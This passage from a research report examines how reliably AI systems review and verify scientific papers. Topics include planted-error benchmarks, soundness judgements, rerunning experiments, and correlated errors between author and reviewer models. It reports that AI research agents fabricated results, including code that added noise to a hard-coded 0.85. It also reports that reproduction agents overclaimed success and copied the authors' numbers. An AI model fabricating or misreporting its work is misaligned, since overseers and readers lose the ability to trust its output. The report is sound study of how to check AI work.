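Not every planted error makes a claim unsound. A typo doesn't, and a galaxy count that is off by ten probably doesn't either. A reviewer could catch many such errors and still miss a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support.

Litvak suggests a way to estimate how common each type of error is. Run the best reviewers on real papers, sort the errors they find by type, and correct each count for the errors they probably missed:

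estimated errors of type t = errors found ÷ rₜ

If the reviewers find five errors of a type for which their recall is 10%, there are probably about 50 in total. Experts would first have to confirm that the five are real, and the estimate still assumes that recall is the same for natural errors as for planted ones. As Litvak acknowledges, the method also can't estimate the number of errors that no system can catch. The number found and the recall would both be zero, so dividing one by the other would not give an estimate.

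## Judging whether the evidence supports the conclusion

A paper can have correct numbers, valid proofs and accurate citations and still be unsound. Suppose a research agent tries to make a language model more honest by training it on 5,000 honest answers, and the share of honest answers on a test rises from 62% to 78%. Both figures are right, and the code has no bugs. The agent concludes that the model learned honesty from the examples. But the agent never trained a second copy of the model on 5,000 ordinary answers in the same style. If that copy would also have reached 78%, the honesty of the examples made no difference. Without this control, the result doesn't support the conclusion, even if the conclusion is true.

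A reviewer can often find a wrong number by comparing two parts of a paper. To find a missing control, it has to think of another explanation for a result and notice that no experiment rules it out. It also has to decide whether the gap matters, because every study leaves some explanations untested and many are far-fetched. Zubeldia and colleagues left missing controls and interpretive judgement out of their benchmark because these are hard to quantify and generally lack a clear right answer. High recall on planted errors is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer can judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion.

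### Papers with broken reasoning

Dycke and Gurevych (2026), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested the skill more directly. They treat a paper as a chain in which methods produce results, results support conclusions, and conclusions support the main findings. Using GPT-4o-mini, they mapped this chain in 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing. They then made 931 altered copies, of which 391 had a broken link. There were three ways of breaking one:

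- Overstate a finding. A claim to beat text-only models and earlier speech models became a claim to beat all existing models.
- Add an unsupported result to a conclusion. One paper reported a 5% gain in accuracy, and the altered copy also claimed a gain of 7%.
- Weaken a result that a conclusion depends on. One score fell from 0.907 to 0.807.

The other 540 copies had harmless changes, such as British spelling, a few typos or tables moved to the end.

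Twelve automated reviewers then reviewed the originals and the copies. If a reviewer notices broken reasoning, its reviews of the broken copies should contain more comments about soundness, fewer positive statements and lower scores. None of the twelve responded significantly differently to broken reasoning than to harmless changes on any of these measures. The largest difference, averaged over the three measures, was 0.13 standard deviations. Dycke and Gurevych also built an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the flaw and lowered its score, and its difference was 1.7 standard deviations.

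The reviewers may still have mentioned some of the flaws. The test measured changes in the whole review, so one correct comment among fifteen might barely register. Even after harmless edits, only 27% to 57% of the points in the old and new reviews matched, depending on the reviewer, and this variation could hide a small real effect. The edits meant to introduce flaws may not all have done so, either. Human annotators judged that 90% of them made the paper less sound, but the annotators often disagreed with one another. The safest reading is that broken reasoning had little effect on the reviewers' overall assessments, which is still a problem for anyone who relies on their scores.

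### Would newer models do better?

Dycke and Gurevych ran that test in mid-2025 on models that were weak even then: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, a smaller DeepSeek model and Microsoft's Phi-4. They also tested three purpose-built systems: TreeReviewer (run on GPT-4o-mini), DeepReviewer (based on Phi-4) and Reviewer2 (based on Llama 2, a 2023 model).

Newer models are much better at a related task. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) rewrote experiments from published machine-learning papers as proposals of about 1,000 words each. They then made a copy of each proposal with one flaw in its method, typically by changing 2% of the text. About a fifth of the flaws were confounded comparisons, in which something else changes along with the factor under test, as in the honesty experiment. A model saw both versions and had to choose the sounder one. It did this twice,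 with the order reversed the second time, and got credit only if it was right both times, so guessing would score 25%.

On 1,858 pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43% and the newer Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the pairs it answered, but declined about 8% of them.

Models sometimes identified a flaw when a pair of designs was shown in one order, then chose the flawed design when the order was reversed. The published scores imply that Opus 4.6 chose correctly in only one of the two orders for about 46% of the pairs. In 92% of those cases, its explanation for the correct choice identified the planted flaw. One model called excluding failed cases a red flag in one order and praised it in the other. Models also tended to prefer a flawed design if it was more specific or followed common practice.

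The scores could understate the models' judgement. Ebadian and colleagues estimate that only 86% of the pairs are valid, and they removed pairs that a panel of models found easy. But the task is also easier than reviewing a single paper, because the model can focus on the differences between two nearly identical designs and can assume that one is worse.

### Rejecting bad proposals before anyone runs them

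In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models one proposal at a time and had them judge whether it was sound. An automated research system needs this skill to avoid spending time and computing power on experiments that can't answer their question.

The proposals came from papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, between 2022 and 2026. Ho, Liu and colleagues kept papers whose human reviewers were fairly confident and agreed about soundness, and dropped those with middling scores. A language model then extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan, but not the results. This produced 1,099 proposals, 458 with low soundness scores and 641 with high ones.

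Twelve models judged each proposal under two prompts. The standard prompt asked for a structured assessment, and the strict one told the model to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. The table shows the average across all twelve models and individual results for three.

| Model | Flawed proposals rejected, standard prompt | Sound proposals rejected, standard prompt | Flawed proposals rejected, strict prompt | Sound proposals rejected, strict prompt |
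|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 26% | 8% | 80% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28% | 3% | 72% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26% | 4% | 89% | 64% |

Under the standard prompt, the models approved 74% of the flawed proposals on average. The strict prompt cut this to 20%, but the models then recognised only 36% of the sound proposals as sound.

The strict prompt made the models reject more proposals, but it didn't make them better at telling flawed proposals from sound ones. The models rejected flawed proposals 18 percentage points more often than sound ones with the standard prompt, and 16 points more often with the strict prompt. Only 47% of the proposals rejected under the strict prompt were flawed, little better than the 42% that would result from rejecting every proposal. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose gap grew from 25 points to 39.

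The models could recognise obvious flaws. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments badly mismatched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The models seem to struggle with subtler flaws.

The conference reviewers had read the full papers, so they may have marked some down for faults that don't appear in the proposals. To check this, twelve machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. The models still approved 65% of those that the researchers called unsound. However, the published percentages imply that the researchers and the conference reviewers agreed on only about 80% of the same proposals, so even a very good model would seem to make many mistakes by either standard.

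### Where AI reviews beat human reviews

The evidence is much more favourable when the task is to write useful comments. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI reviewers, which could also read the papers' supplementary files and code.

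A criticism passed the study's composite measure if it was correct, highly significant and backed by enough evidence. On average, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms of a paper passed, compared with 48.2% for the paper's top-rated human reviewer and 36.2% for the lowest-rated. The rates for Claude Opus 4.5 (53.1%) and Gemini 3.0 Pro (50.2%) were not significantly different from the top-rated human's.

GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct less often than the top human's (86.2% compared with 92.3%). It came out ahead mainly because its correct criticisms were more often important. But the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged about nine, and a short list of a reviewer's best points should have a higher pass rate than a long one. In total, the top-rated humans made about twice as many criticisms that passed (544 compared with 259, counting a criticism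 twice if two scientists rated it).

A later test suggests that the limit of five criticisms may not matter much. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.4 make up to 15, its pass rate rose slightly, from 94% to 95%. However, a language model judged the criticisms in that test, and it passed 89% of GPT-5.2's, while the scientists had passed 60%. The two sets of papers differed slightly, but the language model was probably more lenient than the scientists.

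According to the scientists' comments, the AI reviewers checked statistics carefully and read the authors' code, which one scientist admitted not doing regularly because it takes so long. Their most common weakness was ignorance of a field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis, but a scientist explained that CERN, the physics laboratory, normally keeps this information internal. The AI reviewers also reported that things were missing when they were in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of air pollution had not corrected a known bias in its climate models, although the paper described the correction and included the equation.

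*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the AAAI-26 conference in which an AI system reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 each. The system examined each paper in stages, drafted a review, then criticised and revised the draft. In a survey with 5,834 responses, respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The AI reviews' largest lead was in identifying technical errors, where they scored 0.67 points higher on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents also thought that AI reviews made more technical errors of their own and dwelt more on minor issues.

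The survey measured opinions, and nobody checked whether the errors were real. The comparison also depends on who answered. Authors gave 65% of the ratings of human reviews but 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, and programme committee members gave most of the rest. Authors may resent human reviewers, who can get their papers rejected. Biswas and colleagues report that committee members preferred AI reviews less strongly than authors did. Participation was voluntary, so the respondents may not be typical.

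The pilot didn't test whether AI can decide which papers are sound, because the AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. Among committee members who responded, 49% said the AI review missed points a human would probably have caught, and only 14% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

### Why good criticism is not a dependable verdict

A list of criticisms is useful if the good ones help the reader more than the bad ones waste their time. An author can ignore a mistaken comment, and a missed flaw leaves the paper no worse than it was. Judging whether a conclusion is sound is more demanding. To correctly call it sound, and for good reason, a reviewer must look for every flaw that would overturn the conclusion and judge that the flaws it found would not.

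In the honesty experiment, a reviewer might make five correct and helpful comments about the test questions and the statistics, then approve the paper without noticing the missing control. Its comments would have perfect precision, but its verdict would be wrong. Another reviewer might notice the missing control but call some flaw fatal in every paper it reads. Its comment about the control would be valuable, but the author would learn nothing from its rejection. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of research on AI in scientific publishing, that a helpful review is not proof of a reliable evaluation.

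In *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, Jin (2026) measured this difference on 48 papers about AI safety and alignment, half accepted by major conferences and half rejected. Jin compared the concerns in AI reviews with those of the human reviewers. Jin counted a concern as decisive if the area chair, the senior reviewer who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision, treated it as a reason to reject the paper.

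Claude Opus, given a single prompt, found 68% of the decisive concerns in the rejected papers. But it called 52% of its own concerns decisive in rejected papers and 49% in accepted ones, so its severity ratings barely distinguished the two groups. In one accepted paper, the human reviewers had a moderate concern about the lack of formal validation for a measure, which the authors resolved. The AI reviewer called the same issue fatal. In the best of the six configurations that Jin tested, only 36% of the concerns that the AI called decisive matched one that the area chair had treated as decisive.

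OpenAIReview caught 71.6% of planted errors when it ran on GPT-5.5, but found only 22% of the decisive concerns when Jin ran it on Claude Opus. The different model may explain part of the gap, but the tasks also differ. Many planted errors are local mistakes, while an area chair may reject a paper because its experiments don't test its main claim. On *CLAIMCHECK*, a benchmark from Ou, Walden and colleagues (2025), the models tested could classify the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, but did worse than experts at identifying which of the paper's claims each weakness disputed. A reviewer has to identify the disputed claim before it can judge whether the evidence still supports it.

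Turning a written review into a verdict adds more error. Most of the systems in Jin's study gave no explicit decision, so Jin inferred one from each review. The results depended heavily on who read the reviews and what rules they used. When Jin switched the single-prompt system from Claude Opus to GPT-4o, the share of accepted papers that it appeared to favour rose by 46 to 96 percentage points, depending on the reader and the rules.

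Jin's standard is uncertain because an area chair may accept a paper with a serious flaw. An AI reviewer that correctly calls the flaw decisive would then lose credit. Human verdicts also vary a great deal. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, in which two committees independently reviewed about 10% of the submissions. In each experiment, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Some of that disagreement was probably about importance rather than soundness, but an AI reviewer trained to copy such decisions would learn from very noisy examples.

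## Re-running the work instead of reading it

A reviewer who reads the honesty experiment may notice that it lacks a control, but someone has to run the control to find out whether it would have changed the result.

Re-running the work usually gives stronger evidence than reading about it. The author chose every sentence of the paper, and a reader can only check those sentences against each other and against outside knowledge. A rerun produces a new result, which may differ from the one in the paper. It also leaves code and logs that a third person can use to check the rerun itself.

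### Four checks and what each one settles

The table orders four checks from the most conclusive to the least. The questions also become broader further down.

| Check | Question it settles | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | Does the conclusion follow from the stated definitions and assumptions? | The formal statement may not say what its author meant |
| Rerunning the code | Does this code, with this data, produce the reported number? | The code may contain a bug or differ from the method in the paper |
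| Fresh analysis of the same data | Does another analyst reach the same conclusion? | The data may be biased, or show an effect by chance |
| New experiment | Does the result appear again in new data? | The new experiment may repeat a flaw in the original design, such as a revealing file name |

In the honesty experiment, rerunning the code could confirm the reported figure of 78% honest answers. Reanalyzing the model's answers might show that the agent had counted evasive answers as honest. Only a new experiment could supply the missing control. A proof checker would not help, because nobody has a formal definition of honesty.

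### Proofs that a computer has checked

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics in enough detail that a computer can check it. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the ones before. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the proof looks or whether a person or an AI wrote it.

The classification of finite simple groups shows how much this can add to human reading. It lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, the mathematical objects that describe symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In October 2026 the company announced a complete Lean version of 43.1 million lines, which dozens of AI agents directed by its staff had produced in 24 days.

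The work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains the most serious. The classification depends on a theorem whose 1986 proof relied on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is true, but for 40 years it had rested on an unsound published proof. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it by another route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

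A proof checker can't tell whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A two-line Lean version that looks right is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

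People would notice that mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the kernel will accept the proof. Suppose the definition of one family in the classification were so broad that it covered every finite simple group. Mathematicians could then easily prove that every such group is on the list, but they would learn nothing from the proof.

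To rule this out, someone has to read the definitions. The classification needs about 5,600 lines of them, which is far less to read than the 43.1 million lines. In November 2026, the Xena post's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 that belong to no infinite family. According to the post, the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom managed to prove it. The proof is good evidence that no definition is too narrow, since a group missing from the list would make the theorem false, but it is weaker evidence that none is too broad.

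Sometimes a paper's Lean code doesn't state its main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, some with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems that came with code, Xena counted about 38 whose code did not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code might assume that a computer had checked the conjecture.

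Running the checker can also take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, the post's author couldn't compile them until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a bug in its kernel, so it can make mistakes. But these problems are much narrower than the question of whether a human or AI reader has followed a 15,000-page argument.

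### When the answer key is wrong

Few scientific claims can be written in Lean, but people can often do a calculation twice and compare the answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from experts in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The experts supplied the answers, which the team turned into hard-to-guess numbers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run programs, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3.

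Astra's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. When the experts rechecked these questions, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers turned out to be right. The disagreement showed them where to look, and they could then settle it by redoing the calculation. If they had relied on the original answer key, they would have left correct answers marked wrong. Other benchmarks have similar problems. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had experts regrade leading physics benchmarks and found broken evaluations there too.

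Rechecking disagreements can't reveal an error that the expert and the model share. Two independent calculations are unlikely to reach the same wrong number by chance, but some of the experts used AI tools to solve their problems, so the calculations were not always independent.

A right answer can also come from bad reasoning. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that, in a test of 39 models on 75 quantum field theory problems, models sometimes reached correct answers through reasoning that did not support those answers. A check that compares only final answers would pass these solutions.

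### Comparing AI-written papers with their code

A reader of a paper can't see whether its experiments took place. In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) gave six automated research systems outlines of eight outstanding machine-learning papers and had them produce their own papers. An automated conference review with three AI reviewers accepted 10 of the 37 papers that met the minimum length. Human experts then wrote three reviews of each accepted paper, and 59% of those reviews reported fabricated or unsupported claims. This is a share of reviews, so the share of papers with such claims could be higher or lower.

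Across the ten papers, the AI reviewers' soundness scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the human experts' quality scores, but the correlation for overall ratings was only 0.29. The AI reviewers may have ranked the papers' soundness fairly well but set the bar for acceptance too low.

The human experts also only read the papers. One of the six systems, CycleResearcher, writes papers without running experiments, so it must have invented any experimental results it reported. Yet only 33% of the human reviews of its papers reported fabricated or unsupported claims, the lowest rate for any system with an accepted paper. The sample is tiny, but it suggests people can't reliably recognise an invented result from the text either.

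In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues checked papers against their code. Their method, FabScore, has a coding agent list the numerical results and figures in a paper, compare each with the code and saved logs, and run the code if it still can't tell whether they match. They call a claim fabricated if the data, experiment or result in the paper doesn't match what the agent finds, whether the mismatch is an honest mistake or a deliberate invention.

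FabScore was run on 6,978 claims in 144 AI-written papers. It verified 50.0% of them, classed 21.2% as fabricated and was inconclusive on the other 28.8%. The results varied widely between sources, as the table shows. Agents4Science was a 2025 conference for papers with AI as the main author, and the other three sources are automated research systems.

| Source | Claims | Verified | Undecided | Fabricated | Papers with a fabrication |
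|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS (2026) | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

The accepted conference papers look much better than the rejected ones, partly because FabScore could not decide most of the accepted papers' claims. Of the claims it could decide, 37% were fabricated in the accepted papers and 64% in the rejected ones. The newest system, FARS, did far better than the others, so the 21.2% is a poor guide to what current agents do.

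One conference paper reported a success rate of 85.5% for its method. The paper defined success as reaching a goal within a limited number of steps, but the code ran no experiment and only added random noise to 0.85. Someone had to read the code to discover this, because rerunning it would have produced a similar number, and a checker that compared only the numbers would have approved the result.

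This seems to be typical. Of the 1,479 fabrications, only about 21 were results that conflicted with a rerun, while about 177 conflicted with logs the authors had saved. Most of FabScore's advantage over an ordinary reviewer therefore seems to come from reading the code and logs, and less of it from running the code.

AI reviewers missed more than 85% of the fabrications that FabScore found in the conference papers, mainly because they relied on the text. The comparison doesn't count faults that the reviewers found and FabScore missed, but it shows that a reviewer without the code will miss many serious faults.

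FabScore probably misses many fabrications. Human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 flags it produced with Anthropic's Claude Code in 30 papers, a precision of 98.6%, but they did not search for fabrications it had missed. When Chen, Zhao and colleagues used OpenAI's Codex on the same papers, it produced 337 flags, and the experts confirmed 270. If both agents divided the papers into claims in the same way, Claude Code found at most 53% of the fabrications (142 ÷ 270). The main results also used Claude Code, so the true fabrication rate in the 144 papers could be well above the reported 21.2%.

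### What a failed rerun means

A failed rerun may be the fault of the person or agent doing it. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) asked four AI agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 machine-learning papers. The best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers whose authors had released code, data and trained models. Without the trained models the best rate was 27%, and without the code it was 15%.

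These are not estimates of how many papers are unsound. In 76 of the 400 runs, the agent followed the method but got a number outside the permitted range. Nobody had reproduced the same results by hand on the same computers, so Salunkhe and colleagues could not tell whether the agent, the paper or random variation caused the mismatch. They also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost, and the best current agents would probably do better.

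An agent's report that it has reproduced a result needs checking too. The four agents claimed 128 successes, but an AI auditor that traced each number back to the logs confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes, but only 10 of its runs passed the audit. In nine runs, the main failure was that the agent had repeated a number from the authors' files instead of producing its own. DeepSeek's agent claimed only 19 successes, while the auditor confirmed 27.

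Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a much larger effort that had similar problems. Over 19 days, 1,221 participants used coding agents to check papers from a 2026 machine-learning conference. They confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and falsified or contested at least one in 23%. For 242 papers, independent teams got conflicting results. One failed rerun is a good reason to look at a paper more closely, but it is seldom enough to justify rejecting the paper.

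### A fresh analysis by a language model

*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could analyse a study's data from scratch instead of rerunning its code. This is closer to robustness than to reproducibility, the paper's term, because the models had to write their own code and choose their own methods.

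Holtdirk and colleagues took 180 studies from the SCORE programme. For each study, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 the main claim, the paper and a dataset, but not the original code. The agent analysed the data five times from scratch, and the researchers averaged the five effect sizes and took the majority conclusion. Eleven studies never produced a usable effect size, which left 169.

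The agent reached the original conclusion in 80% of these studies. Its effect size (Cohen's d) was within 0.05 of the original in 24% of them and within 0.20 in 50%. GPT-5.5 and the open model GLM-5.1 gave similar results, reaching the original conclusion in 81% and 83% of studies.

Human analysts had already reanalysed 82 of the studies for Aczel and colleagues' project. The table compares the human and AI reanalyses of those studies. The human figures differ from the ones Aczel and colleagues reported because each study counts once here, however many people analysed it.

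| Agreement with the original study | Claude Opus 4.7 | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion | 95% | 83% |
| Effect size within 0.05 | 40% | 28% |
| Effect size within 0.20 | 65% | 66% |

### Accuracy, or a pull toward the published answer?

A reviewer whose job is to find unsound claims should sometimes disagree with the original study, so agreement in 95% of studies isn't necessarily a good result. The percentages imply that the human analysts failed to reach the original conclusion in about 14 of the 82 studies, and the model in about four. The model must therefore have reached the original conclusion in at least ten of the 14. If the human analysts were right about those studies, the model caught at most four of the 14 doubtful conclusions, a recall of 29%. If they were wrong, the model was the better judge, and the agreement rate doesn't show which is the case.

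The agent may have been drawn toward the published answer, since it had read the paper. Its effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the original ones but at only 0.11 with the human analysts'. Holtdirk and colleagues warn that the agent may have followed a narrower, "paper-anchored" path, while the human analysts were free to choose their own. The low correlation is hard to interpret, though, because a few extreme estimates can distort a correlation across 82 studies.

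The agent is unlikely to have simply copied the published results. Its instructions told it to calculate its answer from the data, and a manual inspection of its reasoning found no sign of cheating. If it had copied the results, it should also have matched the effect size in far more than 40% of studies. Telling the agent to be supportive or sceptical changed the share of effect sizes within 0.05 of the published value by only four percentage points.

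Knowing the expected answer could still bias the agent in a subtler way. An analyst has to decide which participants to include and what to control for, and someone who knows the expected answer may stop at the first reasonable analysis that produces it. The agent did about as well when it saw only the abstract, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because the claim it received already included the direction of the effect. The studies were also old enough that its training data may have included them.

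Chandra and colleagues saw a clear case of a model following the literature too closely. One of their physics problems resembled a published calculation but had different starting data. When Claude Opus 5.5 could search the web, it used the published starting data instead of the data in the problem, a mistake it did not make without web access.

Experimenters could measure how much a paper's reported result influences the agent by giving it a real paper with altered data. If they shuffled which participants were recorded as having received a treatment, any real effect of the treatment would disappear from the data. An accurate agent would then report no effect in nearly every study, while one that relied on the paper would keep reporting the effect. Until someone runs a test like this, the agent's disagreement with a paper is a useful warning, but its agreement adds little confidence.

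Even an accurate reanalysis doesn't show whether the result would hold in new data. For some of the 180 studies, the original data were unavailable, so the agent analysed data from a later replication. It recovered the original effect sizes less often in these studies, as expected given that effects shrank in SCORE's replications.

New experiments are harder to automate when they involve people. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) tests agents on 39 replications in social science without giving them the new data. In machine learning, a new experiment may need only computing time. The runs in RECLAIM cost about $12 each on average. Someone would have to think of the missing control in the honesty experiment, but running it would take one extra training run.

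## Errors that author and reviewer models share

A developer who doubts one AI reviewer can add another, but the second is useful only if it finds errors that the first missed. Two systems have correlated errors when they make mistakes on the same items more often than they would by chance. Both systems may be reviewers, or one may be the model that wrote the paper. A correlation between author and reviewer is more dangerous, and researchers have studied it less.

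### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share m of the errors in a set of papers, and their misses have a correlation of r. Then:

share of errors that both miss = m² + r × m(1 − m)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the overlap added by the correlation. If each reviewer misses 30% of the errors, 9% get past both reviewers when their misses are independent and 19.5% when r is 0.5. When r is 1, both miss the same 30%, so the second reviewer catches none of the errors the first missed.

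Zubeldia and colleagues measured r for pairs of reviewers on their astrophysics papers and got values from 0.2 to 0.54. For Skepthical and Claude Code with the long prompt, r was 0.27. The two systems missed 29% and 39% of the errors. The formula, adjusted for unequal miss rates, implies that they missed about 17% of the errors in common, compared with 11% if their misses had been independent. For errors in citations and numbers, r was close to zero. Between Claude Code and the combined catches of three single models that used the same long prompt, r was higher (0.48), which suggests that reviewers with the same instructions tend to find the same errors.

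Some errors are hard for any reader to catch, and they raise the correlation between every pair of reviewers, so a high correlation doesn't prove that two systems reason alike. Replacing one of the models wouldn't help catch those errors.

### How often different models give the same wrong answer

The largest study of shared mistakes, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used multiple-choice questions to compare over 350 models, most of them on two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other, which had 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models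 from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated link, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures agreement between models with CAPA, which corrects for their accuracy. CAPA is calculated like Cohen's kappa for human annotators, except that chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. If two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions, they would agree 52% of the time by chance (49% with both right and 3% with both picking the same wrong option). If they actually agree 76% of the time, their CAPA is 0.5, halfway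 between chance and full agreement. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. CAPA still treats all wrong options as equally tempting, so it doesn't fully solve the problem with random choice.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes.

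Both studies used models that are now out of date. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 newer ones, including a version of GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. To set a fairer baseline for each pair of models, it used the other 36 to estimate how likely models were to choose each wrong answer. Pairs still shared more wrong answers than this baseline predicted, but the excess was modest, at roughly 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

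Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to choose models that fail differently. They compressed pairs of models' writing together, since texts with similar patterns compress into a smaller file. The excess was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the least similar. A developer might therefore choose reviewers whose writing differs in structure, although nobody has yet shown that this improves review.

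Multiple-choice tests differ from research, and models' errors can be more correlated when they have to produce a number instead. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The human figure comes from other research, so the comparison is rough. Bad luck also makes forecasters' errors correlate, because when an event they all thought unlikely happens, they are all wrong in the same direction.

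*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models made similar errors when guessing how strongly each factor in a dataset was related to an outcome with the other factors held fixed. Across 34 guesses, their errors had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. Part of the reason was that all three models confused this relationship with the factor's relationship to the outcome on its own. Children with bigger shoes read better, for example, but the difference mostly disappears among children of the same age. If an author model made this mistake in a paper, a reviewer model prone to the same mistake would probably approve it.

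### Why several reviewers still catch more

These correlations may seem to conflict with the planted-error tests. Pooling several systems raised recall from 71% to 93% in Litvak's test, and it also helped in Nguyen and colleagues' test.

The two kinds of study measure different things. The 60% figure from Kim, Garg and colleagues covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often both were wrong. Two models could give the same wrong answer every time they both fail, yet rarely fail on the same question. The pooled scores count an error as caught if any system reports it, and they leave out the false alarms that each extra system adds.

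Litvak's results are also strong evidence that the eleven systems' misses are correlated. All eleven missed the same seven of the 100 errors. If they had missed errors independently, the expected number missed by all eleven would be about 0.015, which is the product of their miss rates multiplied by 100.

Pooling reviewers can greatly reduce the share of errors missed even if there are a few that none of them can catch. Suppose every reviewer misses the same 7% of errors, and each independently misses about a quarter of the rest, for a total miss rate of 30%. The correlation between any two reviewers' misses is then only 0.18. Two reviewers together miss 13% of the errors, three miss 8%, and ten miss 7%. The last seven reviewers add almost nothing, despite the large gain from pooling the first three.

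Pooling the faults that different models find also works better than voting on them. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images and reports that their errors had a correlation of 0.67 within model families and 0.53 between families. By one measure, the 17 models were worth fewer than three independent voters. A review system that reports only the faults most of its models agree on will raise fewer false alarms, but it will also discard real faults that only one model found.

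In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested whether adding a different model as a reviewer catches more errors than running the same one again. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Song also excluded one set of Claude reviews because they might not be raw model output, and the remaining Claude records could not be fully verified.

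### When the reviewer resembles the author

An author model that notices an error will usually fix it, so the errors that reach a reviewer are mostly the ones the author missed. If author and reviewer each miss a share m of errors, with a correlation of r, the formula for joint misses gives:

reviewer's miss rate on errors the author missed = m + r(1 − m)

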